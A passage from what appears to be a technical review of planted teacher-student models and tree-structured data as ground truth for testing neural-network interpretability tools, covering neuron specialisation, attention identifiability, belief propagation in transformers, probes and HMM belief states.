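where μ_ℓ measures the strength of the degree-ℓ part of σ, and v′_j is a readout weight of the student. The overlaps enter the cubic part as cubes. An overlap of 0.08 cubed is about 0.0005. With k = 75 and all readout weights equal to 1, even if all 5,625 pairs had overlaps of this size and the same sign, the inner sum divided by k would be only about 0.04. If instead each student neuron has an overlap of 0.9 with its own teacher neuron, those 75 pairs alone contribute 0.73. A student of this size therefore cannot reproduce the cubic part without some large overlaps, however it was trained. (A vastly wider student could, by adding up a huge number of small ones.)

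The same reasoning explains why a purely quadratic activation prevents recovery. Suppose the teacher has two hidden neurons that compute a and b, and outputs a² + b². A student whose neurons compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 gives the same output when it squares and adds them. The outputs would differ if both networks cubed these values instead. In general, if σ(x) = x² and the readout weights are equal, the output depends on the hidden weight matrix W only through the product WᵀW, which any rotation of the neurons leaves unchanged. Barbier and colleagues point out that Gaussian weights don't help choose among these rotations, because the rotated weights are just as probable as the originals. So no amount of data can identify the teacher's neurons, even if the student predicts perfectly.

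### From committee machines to wide networks

Physicists first studied specialisation in committee machines, small networks that combine the outputs of a few hidden neurons. Barbier and colleagues cite papers by Barkai, Hansel and Sompolinsky from 1992 and by Schwarze from 1993. With few examples, the student's neurons all learn roughly the same average of the teacher's neurons. Past a critical number of examples, proportional to the input dimension d, each begins to match a different teacher neuron. These calculations assumed that the hidden layer stays small as the input grows, which severely limits the functions the network can express.

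Barbier and colleagues extended the theory to hidden layers whose width k is proportional to the input dimension d. As d grows, they keep the ratio α = n/d² fixed, so the number of examples n is comparable to the number of weights. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from spin-glass physics, to calculate the lowest possible error and the overlap between the teacher and a student drawn at random from the posterior.

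With one hidden layer, they found two phases. When α is small, the student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, and its overlaps stay near zero. They call this phase universal because the error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Above a threshold, individual student neurons align with the teacher's. For a ReLU teacher with k = d/2, very little noise and equal readout weights, the threshold is α = 0.22, or about 5,000 examples when d = 150. With Gaussian readout weights, it is 0.02, or about 450 examples.

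The second threshold is so low because neurons do not all specialise together. A neuron with a large readout weight affects the labels more, so the data contain more information about it. In one case, half the teacher's neurons had readout weights of ±1.34 and the other half ±0.45. The half with larger weights specialised first. With tanh, the other half followed only near α = 5, and the error then fell only slightly. When the readout weights vary continuously, the transitions form a continuous sequence, and neurons with readout weights near zero remain unrecovered even with a lot of data.

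Networks with two hidden layers learn starting from the input side. In the equations, the second layer's overlap can be non-zero only if the first layer's is. With Gaussian readout weights, the first layer specialises at a smaller α than the second. The student can also learn the product of the two layers' weight matrices partly independently of either matrix, much as it can learn WᵀW without W. For three or more layers, Barbier and colleagues simplified the problem by using activations with no linear or quadratic part. All layers then specialise at the same threshold, but beyond it the overlap is still highest in the first layer and falls with depth. Deeper teachers also need more data per layer.

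Simulations support these predictions. With d = 150 and k = 75, Barbier and colleagues drew ReLU and tanh students from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based sampling method, and the test errors followed the theoretical optimum. A random-feature model, which keeps its hidden weights random and trains only the readout, did worse despite having 33,750 features, about three times the student's parameter count. In further runs with d = 200, the measured overlaps also followed the predicted ones for each group of neurons. However, the sampler started close to the teacher's weights in all these runs. They are good evidence that the specialised solution exists and has the predicted error, but they do not show that a student starting from scratch would find it.

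The theory is also uncertain in places. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that it is exact for one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part, and they have a partial proof for a special case. They are less sure about activations with a quadratic part, such as ReLU. For the purely quadratic activation, where recovery is impossible, their equations seem to predict some recovery when the hidden layer is narrower than the input. This may be a numerical error, because the function they maximise is almost flat there. Either way, a predicted overlap should not serve as an answer key when the real one can be measured.

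### Where ordinary training gets stuck

Barbier and colleagues also trained students from random starting weights, using both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks. In one set of Adam runs on the ReLU teacher, α was 5, more than twenty times the threshold for equal readout weights. The lowest possible error was about 0.00001, and the lowest without specialisation was about 0.012. The students' error quickly fell to about twice the lowest error without specialisation and then stayed there for a long time.

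The optimal prediction averages over many students drawn from the posterior, and a single draw has twice the error of that average. The factor of two therefore means that Adam did about as well as one random draw from the set of unspecialised solutions. With tanh, where there is no quadratic part to learn, Adam did better and levelled off near the error of the average.

How long the students stay stuck depends on d and on the readout weights. When the readout weights were all equal, or each +1 or −1, the number of updates needed to escape grew with d, and an exponential curve fitted this growth better than a power law. For Gaussian readout weights, the tests were inconclusive. Varied readout weights plausibly help because the strongest neurons can specialise first, whereas equal ones make the transition abrupt. This resembles the hard phase of the spiked matrix, but the evidence is limited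 to curves fitted to runs at modest sizes, and there is no proof that every fast algorithm fails. Students at those sizes eventually specialise. With equal readout weights fixed at the teacher's values, Adam needed roughly 10,000 to 100,000 updates, and at least ten times more when it also learned the readout weights.

Practitioners often make the student wider than the teacher, which reduces the error but does not seem to produce specialisation. Barbier and colleagues trained students with up to several hundred hidden neurons on labels from a teacher with 100. The students did not reach the specialised solution, and one with 500 hidden neurons had about the error expected from averaging five unspecialised students of the teacher's size.

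In a network with two hidden layers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo got stuck in a state where only the first layer had specialised, as the theory predicts. Adam, on the same kind of problem, stopped earlier, with neither layer specialised. So two methods can produce networks that contain different amounts of the teacher's features, even when the architecture and the kind of data are the same.

### Using specialisation to test a tool

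Barbier and colleagues' results suggest how to build a test for interpretability tools, although the team did not test any. A tool that claims to find the features a network computes with should report the teacher's neurons if the student has specialised, and not otherwise. Reporting them for an unspecialised student is wrong even though those neurons produced the data and the student may predict 97 percent of the variance.

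The experimenter has both sets of weights, so they can check whether a student has specialised by computing the overlap matrix between student and teacher. This works however the student was trained, and if the student is wider than the teacher, the matrix is rectangular. Few other planted models allow such a direct check on the network itself. The check is needed because the number of examples alone does not determine whether a student has specialised. Below the threshold, a student can have done so only by chance or by starting near the teacher, and a student trained on more examples may or may not have specialised.

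The experimenter could even train two students with the same architecture and the same data, with α well above the threshold. One would start near the teacher's weights and stay specialised, and the other would start at random and get stuck without specialising. A good tool should find the teacher's neurons only in the first. This setup faces the second half of Furman's dilemma, since nobody trains a real network by starting it near the solution. Using a small d can avoid this problem, because a randomly started student can then specialise by itself, given enough updates.

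Scoring should not penalise a tool for failing to find teacher neurons with tiny readout weights, because the student may never have recovered them. In a network with two hidden layers, the right answer may be the teacher's neurons in the first layer and none in the second. For an unspecialised student, the correct description is a quadratic function of the input. Any rotation of the neurons describes a purely quadratic network equally well, so presenting one set of directions as the true features is arbitrary.

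The test is also easy in one respect, because each teacher feature sits in a single neuron of a specialised student. A tool that just listed the student's neurons would get a perfect score. The test can reveal that a sparse autoencoder splits or blends neurons, but it cannot show whether a method can recover features spread across many neurons, which toy models of superposition are designed to test.

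### Attention to position or to content

Transformers, the networks behind language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each represented by a vector. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the sequence. It computes the weights by comparing tokens in pairs and passing the scores through softmax, a function that makes them positive and sum to 1. The comparison normally uses two learned matrices, the query and key matrices. Solvable models of attention usually simplify this by making the two equal, or "tied".

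In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) analyse a teacher whose attention mixes a semantic part, which depends on what the tokens are, with a positional part, which depends only on where they are. A parameter ω sets the positional share. The main example has two tokens and ω = 0.3, and the student's query and key matrices reduce to a single trainable vector.

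That vector can align with the teacher's vector or with the positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Cui and colleagues call the first overlap θ and the second m. They found two minima of the training loss, a positional one with θ = 0 and m > 0, and a semantic one with m = 0 and θ > 0. The positional minimum is lower when the number of examples per dimension, n/d, is below a critical value, and the semantic minimum is lower above it. The critical value generally rises with ω, because a weaker semantic part is harder to detect.

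This is an attractive test case for interpretability because the two solutions correspond to two explanations that researchers commonly give for real attention heads, and the experimenter can read the right one directly from θ and m. In the positional solution, the student's vector still multiplies the tokens as well as their position codes, so its attention weights still vary with content, but along a direction unrelated to the teacher's. A tool would therefore be wrong if it reported, based on this variation, that the student had learned the teacher's semantic rule.

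Prediction error partly indicates which solution a student has found. In the main example, the attention layer does worse below the critical value than a linear model that can use only positions. In every setup that Cui and colleagues tried, it overtakes the linear model only at or above the critical value. Two-layer networks behave somewhat similarly, in that linear regression matches the best possible accuracy below their specialisation threshold.

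However, the theory identifies only the lowest minimum, and gradient descent may not reach it. To confirm their predictions at d = 1,000, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent at the position code to reach the positional minimum and at the teacher's vector to reach the semantic one. From random starts, training could reach either minimum or get stuck somewhere else, so the experimenter again has to measure the overlaps of the trained network.

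### When only a product of weights is identifiable

The student's matrix in that model is extremely narrow, but real query and key matrices have widths comparable to the dimension d of the token vectors. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues analyse this wider case in *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025). Their teacher has a d-by-r weight matrix W, with r proportional to d, and the student is given the teacher's full table of attention weights for each of about d² random sequences.

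The attention scores depend on W only through the product S = WWᵀ (up to a scale factor). Rotating the columns of W leaves S unchanged, so the student can learn S but not W. Networks with quadratic activations have the same limitation, and the simplest version of this model is mathematically equivalent to such a network. A tool should therefore recover S, which defines the comparison between tokens. The teacher's outputs cannot support any meaning the tool assigns to individual columns of W.

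With softmax, the student can recover S exactly once it has enough data, and a count of unknowns gives the right number of examples. A symmetric matrix of rank r has about dr − r²/2 free numbers. A sequence of T tokens has T(T+1)/2 distinct pairwise scores, and the attention table reveals all but one of them, because softmax ignores a constant added to every score. Dividing the first count by the second gives the threshold that Boncoraglio and colleagues derive for r below d:

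n/d² = 2(ρ − ρ²/2) / (T² + T − 2), with ρ = r/d

For two tokens and r = d/2, this is 0.1875, or 1,875 sequences when d = 100. If the teacher instead uses hardmax, which reveals only the token with the highest score, the error in S shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n but never reaches zero. Softmax is therefore the better choice for experiments that need an exact answer key.

Gradient training does much better here than on the networks with discrete readout weights. Boncoraglio and colleagues trained students with Adam from random starts. A single student's error was above the optimum, but averaging the matrices S from many runs gave an error compatible with it. Both single and averaged students seemed to recover S perfectly at the theoretical threshold. Nobody yet understands why, and the theory behind the threshold uses the replica method, so the result is encouraging but not a guarantee.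 It also covers only the single-layer model with tied matrices and Gaussian tokens.

### Planted couplings and the wrong architecture

So far the student has had nearly the same form as the teacher. *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2023) compares a student whose architecture fits the planted model with students whose architecture does not. The data come from a Potts model, which describes interacting particles that can each be in one of several states, or "colours". A planted matrix J specifies which positions in a sequence influence each other, and a second matrix U specifies how similar the colours are. The student receives a sequence with one position hidden and learns to predict the colour at that position, much as some language models train by predicting missing words.

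In this model, the probability that position i has colour c, given all the others, is proportional to

exp( β Σ_j J_ij (U s_j)_c )

where s_j encodes the colour at position j and β controls the strength of the interactions. Rende and colleagues show that a single layer of "factored" attention computes an expression of exactly this form. In factored attention, the attention weights A_ij depend only on the positions, and the vectors being averaged depend only on the colours. If the layer sets A equal to βJ and its value matrix equal to U, it makes the optimal prediction. (Softmax weights are non-negative and add up to 1 in each row, so the match is exact only for couplings that fit this pattern, up to an overall scale.)

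Training on the prediction task is equivalent to the pseudo-likelihood method, which statisticians use to estimate couplings. Its estimates converge to the true values as the number of sequences grows. In an experiment with 3,000 sequences of 20 positions and 20 colours, ordinary stochastic gradient descent brought the factored layer to the optimal error, and its attention map reproduced J. This is an unusually clean positive control because the planted matrix, the optimal predictor and the trained weights all match, and the student did not have to start near the answer.

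The agreement breaks down with standard attention, where both positions and colours influence the attention weights. A single standard layer did not reach the optimal error, and its attention map only partly resembled J. A three-layer transformer predicted better, but there was no straightforward way to combine its layers' maps into one. Rende and colleagues showed the average of the last two layers' maps, which is reasonable but need not correspond to anything the network computes.

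A tool that extracted J from the three-layer transformer would be correct about the data and might also be correct about the network. But the planted couplings alone could not show whether it was correct about the network, and we could not compute a simple overlap, because no single matrix in the network has the same role as J. Barbier and colleagues likewise leave teachers of a different kind from the student to future work, although they expect their theory to extend to teachers that are fully connected networks of another shape. They also tested more realistic inputs by feeding shrunken images of handwritten digits to a random teacher. The predicted error remained accurate except when data were scarce, but the student still had the teacher's architecture.

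## Transformers trained on tree-structured data, compared with belief propagation

An ordinary transformer trained on data from a hidden tree can be compared with belief propagation (BP), since there are no teacher weights to compare with its own. BP is exact on trees, so an experimenter can calculate the best possible prediction for any input and then investigate whether the network reaches it by similar steps. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed comparison of this kind.

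### The planted tree and its filter

The data are sequences of 16 symbols from an alphabet of four. To generate each sequence, a program picks a symbol for the root of a tree, gives it a pair of children, and repeats this for each new symbol until the tree reaches four levels below the root. The 16 symbols at the bottom, the leaves, form the sequence, and the network is never given their ancestors. A fixed table gives the probability M_abc that a parent a produces the left child b and the right child c. Each of the four symbols can produce four of the 16 possible pairs, with unequal probabilities, and no two symbols can produce the same pair. Anyone who knows the table can therefore work out the root with certainty from a complete set of leaves.

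A filtering parameter k removes the upper part of this hierarchy. At k = 0 the tree is complete. At higher values, the program draws the 2^k symbols at level k independently given the root, each with the same probabilities as in the complete tree, and generates pairs as usual below that level. Strong correlations then extend only within blocks of 2^(4−k) leaves, and at k = 4 the leaves are correlated only through the root. Each value of k has its own exact version of BP, which Garnier-Brun and colleagues call BP_k.

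### Belief propagation by hand

BP makes one pass up the tree and one pass down. The upward message at a node scores each symbol the node might have by how well it explains the leaves below. The downward message scores each symbol by how well it fits all the other leaves. For a parent with two children, the recursions are

up(a) ∝ Σ_bc M_abc · up_left(b) · up_right(c)

down_right(c) ∝ Σ_ab M_abc · down(a) · up_left(b)

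and the left child's downward message has the same form. A visible leaf starts with all its weight on its own symbol, and a masked leaf starts with equal weights on all symbols. At the root, the downward message is the prior.

A small example is a tree with two symbols, X and Y, two levels and four leaves. X produces XX with probability 0.1 and YY with probability 0.9, while Y produces XY or YX with probability 0.5 each. The root is equally likely to be X or Y. The first three leaves are all Y, and the fourth is masked.

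The first pair is YY, so the upward message fixes its parent as X. A root X can have X as its first child only by producing XX, which has probability 0.1 and makes the second parent X. A root Y can do so only by producing XY, which has probability 0.5 and makes the second parent Y. The downward message to the second parent therefore gives Y five times the weight of X. If the second parent is X, the masked leaf must be Y, with weight 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the second parent is Y, the masked leaf must be X, with weight 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The probability that the masked leaf is X is 2.5/(0.9 + 2.5), or about 0.74.

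The same three leaves lead to a different prediction if the algorithm assumes filtered data:

| Version of BP | Assumption | Probability that the masked leaf is X |
|---|---|---|
| BP_2 | All four leaves are independent given the root | 0.35 |
| BP_1 | The two parents are independent given the root | 0.42 |
| BP_0 | The tree is complete | 0.74 |

BP_0 predicts X, while BP_1 and BP_2 predict Y. Each is right about the data it assumes.

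### Outputs that match, including the errors

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and one attention head per layer. They trained some to predict the root and others to predict a single masked leaf. With enough data, both kinds approached the accuracy of exact inference.

For the root of a complete tree, this is weak evidence, because the right answer is certain and a network can find it with only roughly correct internal probabilities. Filling in a masked leaf is more demanding because the branching is random. The best answer is therefore a probability distribution, but the training labels contain only the symbol that was there. Across 10,000 sequences, the network's probabilities were still close to the exact marginals.

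They also tested the masked-leaf networks on sequences of 16 uniformly random symbols. Since every pair of symbols has a parent, the complete tree can generate all 4^16 sequences (about 4.3 billion), although most are very improbable. The networks had trained on at most 262,144 sequences, yet their predictions on the random ones still correlated strongly with BP's, with more scatter than before. A network that had memorised its training data, or learned shortcuts that work only on typical sequences, would not show this correlation.

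In the mismatched test, the network is trained on data with one value of k and tested on data with another. BP for the training value of k is no longer optimal on the test data, and the networks' accuracy fell to the same level as that algorithm's. In the small example, a network trained on complete trees should still predict X with probability 0.74 on filtered data, where Y is the better guess.

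Matching BP_0's accuracy on filtered data is stronger evidence than optimal accuracy on the training distribution. Training pushes every network toward the optimum, and quite different predictors can come close to it because rare inputs have little effect on average accuracy. But training does not push a network toward any particular accuracy on data it has never seen. A network that had learned mostly short-range cues and a few useful long-range ones might do nearly as well as BP_0 on complete trees, but there would be no reason for its accuracy on filtered data to fall to exactly BP_0's level.

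Like any comparison of outputs, the test cannot identify the mechanism, because a program that listed every possible tree and added up their probabilities would make the same errors. The transformer and belief propagation could also be equally accurate but make errors on different inputs, so the direct comparison of their probabilities is needed as well.

The BP_k algorithms are also useful for describing partly trained networks. During training on complete trees, the masked-leaf predictions were closest first to BP_4, then to BP_3, and so on down to BP_0. On the three leaves in the example, the analogous sequence would be 0.35, 0.42 and 0.74. Accuracy rose in steps as the network learned correlations over increasingly long distances. Comparing the predictions only with the optimal answer would have shown that the error was shrinking, but not which part of the tree the network had yet to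 learn.

### Attention blocks and ancestor probes

The attention maps of the masked-leaf networks changed with the filter. At k = 4, attention was nearly uniform. At k = 3, it concentrated on neighbouring leaves, and as k decreased further it formed blocks of about 2^(4−k) leaves. In networks trained on complete trees, early layers attended within small blocks and later layers within larger ones, the same order in which BP combines branches as it moves up the tree. The maps, averaged over 10,000 sequences, indicate where information could move, but not what information moves or what the network does with it.

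To find out what individual tokens contain, Garnier-Brun and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted probes to its activations. Each probe was a small network with 64 hidden units that predicted a leaf's ancestor at one level of the tree from that leaf's activations at one layer. They fitted each probe on 16,384 labelled sequences. The probes could identify a leaf's parent after one layer, its grandparent after two, and so on. Accuracy dropped for ancestors more levels up than the number of layers passed.

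A probe with hidden units might compute the ancestor itself, so the study includes several checks. The probes at different layers had the same size and training data, so the differences between layers must come from the network. Probes fitted only on the first and last positions were somewhat less accurate at the other positions but showed the same progression. The most convincing check used networks trained on filtered data. When these networks processed sequences from complete trees, the probes recovered ancestors only up to the level at which the filter had cut the training data, even though the leaves determined all the ancestors.

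These checks are more persuasive for high ancestors than for low ones. A parent depends on only two leaves, which have 16 possible combinations, and a probe with 64 hidden units could easily store them all. If the first layer just copied the neighbouring leaf into each token, the probe would succeed even though the network had not computed the parent. An ancestor three levels up depends on eight leaves, which have 65,536 combinations, so the network must have done much of the computation before the probe was applied.

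The probe's target is another limitation. BP's messages are distributions, but when all leaves are visible, every ancestor is certain, so the probe only has to predict a symbol. When a leaf is masked, the upward message can be uncertain. In the small example, the message from the second pair to its parent gives X a weight of 0.9 and Y a weight of 0.5. Probing for those two numbers would test more directly whether the network represents BP's messages.

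The probes do not show that the network uses the ancestors to predict masked leaves. Training on masked leaves reduced the number of labelled sequences that a network later needed to learn root classification, even with the earlier layers frozen. A later readout can therefore use the ancestor information, but the original masked-leaf prediction might still rely on something else. An experimenter could test this by replacing the activations that encode one block's ancestor with activations from a sequence with a different ancestor. If the network uses the ancestor as BP does, its predictions outside that block should change by the amount calculated by BP. Garnier-Brun and colleagues report no such intervention.

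### Eight steps in four layers

Even with such an intervention, it would be hard to say that the network runs BP in its usual form. To predict a masked leaf, BP goes up four levels and down four, which would naturally take about eight layers, but the network has only four.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that four layers can be enough by constructing a different recursion. Each token carries a table with one row for each symbol its current ancestor might have. Each row gives a weight to every possible value of the leaf, assuming the ancestor has that row's symbol. Each layer extends the table by one level, using the upward message from the neighbouring branch. At the top, the network adds up the rows, and no downward pass is needed.

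In the small example, the first layer builds a table for the second parent. If that parent is X, the masked leaf is Y with weight 0.9, and if it is Y, the masked leaf is X with weight 0.5. The second layer extends the table to the root. If the root is X, the second parent is X with probability 0.1, so the leaf is Y with weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the root is Y, the second parent is Y with probability 0.5, so the leaf is X with weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the rows gives weights of 0.25 for X and 0.09 for Y, so the probability of X is again 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.74.

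This procedure took two steps instead of four because it multiplies the same numbers in a different order. It needs a little more memory, but each token must hold only 28 numbers, and the trained networks have room for 128. Its outputs are identical to those of ordinary BP, but it never calculates the 5-to-1 odds on the second parent that ordinary BP sends down, so a probe could look for those odds to distinguish the two.

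The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues say it is not an exact explanation of the trained network. It keeps position and content in separate parts of each token and makes attention depend only on position, while training imposes neither constraint. Their results also suggest that layers need not correspond to levels of the tree. On root classification, three-layer networks did about as well as four-layer ones, and only one-layer networks needed far more data. BP takes four upward steps to reach the root, so the shallower networks must combine some of these steps.

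A follow-up gives some support to the single-pass account, though its evidence also comes from probes. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained three-layer transformers to predict the last symbol of a sequence from a fixed three-level tree. After layer k, a linear probe could predict that symbol as well as an ideal predictor that knows only the lowest k levels of rules. This is expected under the single-pass recursion, because summing the rows of the table at any layer gives such a prediction. In ordinary BP, the prediction for the last symbol would not improve until the downward pass.

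### Changing a belief inside the network

In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) carried out the missing kind of intervention on a one-level tree. Each sequence contains triplets of tokens in shuffled order. A triplet has a parent, which is + or −, and two children, which each copy the parent's value with probability p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context). When the network has received only one child from a triplet, it should have a belief about the parent, and this belief should affect its prediction for the other child.

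They trained 45 small networks of 4,051 parameters each and found a direction in the activations just after attention that indicated which value of the parent the evidence favoured. They then added various amounts of this direction and measured the effect on the networks' predictions for the parent and the unseen child. If the parent is + with probability P, Bayes' rule says that the unseen child is + with probability pP + (1 − p)(1 − P). For p = 0.8, raising P from 0.8 to 0.9 should raise the child's probability from 0.68 to 0.74. The two predictions moved together in close agreement with this rule. This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because a single internal change affected two predictions in the right proportion.

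However, the networks unexpectedly average the two child tokens instead of adding their contributions to the log odds. Under Bayes' rule, a second child that agrees with the first doubles the log odds of the parent's value, but with averaging, two agreeing children push the belief no further than one does. Most of the increase comes later, from a normalisation step that divides the activations by their overall size. That size is smaller after two children than after one, so dividing by it enlarges the belief. A researcher who had checked only the outputs and the intervention might well have reported that the network adds log odds.

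The networks had an easier task than those in the hierarchical study, because the parent sometimes appeared as a token and they were trained to predict it directly. In the 16-leaf trees, a masked-leaf network's input never includes an ancestor, and nobody seems to have done the corresponding experiment on those trees.

### When the shape of the tree varies

All sequences in the hierarchical study share one tree shape, so the network does not have to work out which symbols belong together, as a reader must with the words in "I saw him with the binoculars". Probabilistic context-free grammars model this ambiguity with rules that can produce trees of different shapes. Exact inference in these grammars uses the inside-outside algorithm, a generalisation of BP. The inside pass calculates, for every stretch of words and every hidden symbol, the probability that the symbol would produce that stretch.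 The outside pass calculates the probability of producing the rest of the sentence with that symbol in place of the stretch.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that inside-outside gives the best possible masked-word predictions on text from such a grammar. They then trained transformers on text from a grammar based on English and fitted probes to predict how likely each stretch of words was to form a phrase. For two-layer probes on a 12-layer network, the correlation between predicted and exact probabilities was 0.93 for stretches of two words and 0.77 for stretches of ten.

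These figures look less impressive beside a single-layer network's, which were 0.88 and 0.68 with the same probes. With linear probes and ten-word stretches, the correlations were 0.51 for 12 layers and 0.48 for one. A single layer cannot carry out the many successive steps of inside-outside, so most of the correlation probably comes from simpler cues that tend to accompany phrases, though the improvement with depth might reflect parsing.

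Zhao and colleagues also measured how much their probes could learn on their own by giving every word an arbitrary label and training the probes to predict it. On the last layer, the two-layer probe got 69 percent of these labels right and the linear probe 61 percent, although the linear probe was slightly better at predicting tree depth, the real task. A more powerful probe can therefore score higher without revealing more about the network.

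In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-style models on grammars with sentences hundreds of tokens long. Short stretches of these sentences are ambiguous, and resolving them requires dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes inside-outside. The models learned the grammars accurately, and Parley describes their attention patterns as mimicking dynamic programming. As with the attention blocks in the hierarchical study, models could combine the information in different ways and still show this resemblance.

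Behaviour can rule out an algorithm more decisively than it can confirm one. In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) trained transformers to output the parse that CKY, another dynamic-programming algorithm, would find. On a standard English benchmark, their model scored 95.6, against 95.5 for a comparable parser that runs CKY. But on randomly generated grammars, its performance declined as the grammars became more ambiguous. CKY finds the most probable parse however ambiguous the grammar is, so these networks were not running CKY. The English benchmark alone would not have revealed this, because a network can learn to imitate the parses in a set of sentences without finding the best parse under any grammar.

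Parley compared fixed and varying trees, using a grammar in which each hidden symbol produces either two or three others. Three levels of such rules allow 1,872 tree shapes. In networks of six and 12 layers, the highest hidden symbol that the task requires became readable around the middle layer, and the prediction of the last token then improved over the second half. One would expect this order from an inside pass followed by an outside pass. Three-layer networks, which were deep enough for the fixed tree, did not reach the optimum even after about ten million training steps. This type of network therefore seems to organise its computation differently when it also has to discover the shape of the tree. Parley used only linear probes, so it remains untested whether the second half of the network depends on the hidden symbol that the probes find in the middle.

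The amount of training data a network needs does not distinguish these organisations. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) predicts how this amount grows with the number of symbols and rules when a network must identify the root. Transformers and two kinds of convolutional network all followed the prediction, although they process a sequence in quite different ways.

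### Proofs that suitable weights exist

Several theorems show that a network could carry out exact inference on trees or grammars, but they describe different procedures. Zhao and colleagues constructed a transformer that runs inside-outside on sentences of up to L words in 2L − 1 layers. For their English grammar and 25-word sentences, it needs about 1,600 attention heads per layer, whereas the language model BERT has 12. They reduced this to 15 heads by handling only the most common hidden symbols and compressing their probabilities, which made the predictions somewhat worse.

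Other constructions are much shallower or work in a different order. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) presents a transformer that decides whether a sentence belongs to a grammar, in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the sentence's length. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) includes a transformer for data with a hidden tree. The transformer first combines the evidence from many branches in parallel, then reconstructs the hidden states.

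Mei proved a similar result for U-Nets, showing that they can approximate BP on hierarchical data. U-Nets are image networks that compress their input and then expand it, much as BP goes up a tree and then down. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) point out this resemblance in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, but leave open whether trained U-Nets compute anything like BP.

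Because so many constructions are possible, the existence of any one is weak evidence about what a transformer will learn in training. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* itself warns that a transformer may not easily learn a function it can express.

*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) seems at first to close this gap. Coppola gives computer-checked proofs that every transformer of a certain type carries out a weighted form of BP, whatever its weights. These transformers replace the usual activation with the sigmoid function, which turns log odds into probabilities. Each layer performs one round of BP on a graph that the weights define.

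The theorem is general enough to apply to a network with random weights, so it cannot distinguish a network that has learned the planted tree from one that has learned nothing. The graph in the theorem also need not resemble the tree that generated the data. To show that a network had learned the tree, an experimenter would have to find the planted ancestors among the variables of that graph.

Coppola also proved a converse: if a sigmoid transformer gives exact posteriors for all inputs, it must have BP's weights and compute BP's intermediate quantities. This theorem would let an experimenter infer mechanism from behaviour, but only for layers that combine two messages about yes-or-no variables through a sigmoid. The networks in the hierarchical study use ReLU and four symbols, and they match the exact answers only approximately. The single-pass recursion also shows that such a network can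 give BP's answers without computing BP's downward messages.

Nobody in this line of work has yet scored an interpretability tool against a known mechanism. The researchers studied the networks with probes and attention maps, but had no independent record of the networks' steps to check the results against. An experimenter could get such a record by setting one network's weights by hand to run ordinary BP and another's to run the single-pass version. On the three leaves in the example, both networks would give X a probability of 0.74, but only the first would compute the 5-to-1 odds on the second parent. A tool that reported those odds in both networks would be reporting, for the second, a quantity that follows from the data but that the network never computes.

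## Tasks where several known algorithms compete to explain a network

On the tree data, researchers compared trained networks mainly with one algorithm, BP. For some other planted tasks, several known algorithms could plausibly explain what a network does. These algorithms give different answers on some inputs, so experimenters can use those inputs to rule out algorithms before looking inside the network.

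### Belief states in hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates a sequence of tokens from a hidden state. At each step, the state changes according to fixed probabilities, and the new state emits a token. The belief state is the posterior over the current hidden state given the tokens so far. It contains all the information in those tokens that helps predict future ones.

Much of the research uses an HMM called Mess3, which has states 0, 1 and 2 and a matching token for each. At each step, the HMM stays in its current state with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two with probability x. Each state emits its matching token with probability α and otherwise emits one of the other two at random.

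Suppose x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, and the first token is 0. The belief starts at one third for each state, and the token changes it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the second token is also 0, the update has two steps. First the belief moves with the hidden state, so the probability of state 0 becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, and the others become 0.26 each. Then each probability is multiplied by that state's chance of emitting a 0, which gives 0.288, 0.052 and 0.052. Dividing by their sum gives a new belief of about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). In general,

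η′ = η T(z) / sum of the entries of η T(z)

where η is the old belief and the matrix T(z) contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token z. This recursion is BP's forward pass along a chain.

### Belief geometry in the residual stream

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The beliefs that Mess3 sequences produce form a fractal inside it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's next token. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the exact beliefs from the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal, including on inputs left out of the fit. When they instead fitted the probe to beliefs shuffled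 among the inputs, its outputs collapsed to a point.

However, with Mess3 it is hard to tell whether a network represents its belief about the hidden state or only its prediction of the next token. With the settings of this network (x = 0.05 and α = 0.85), the probability that the next token is k equals 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in state k, so a network that represented only its next-token prediction would produce much the same picture.

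Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the network needs it later to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network keeps information that its next prediction doesn't require. However, this geometry appeared only when the probe used all the layers together.

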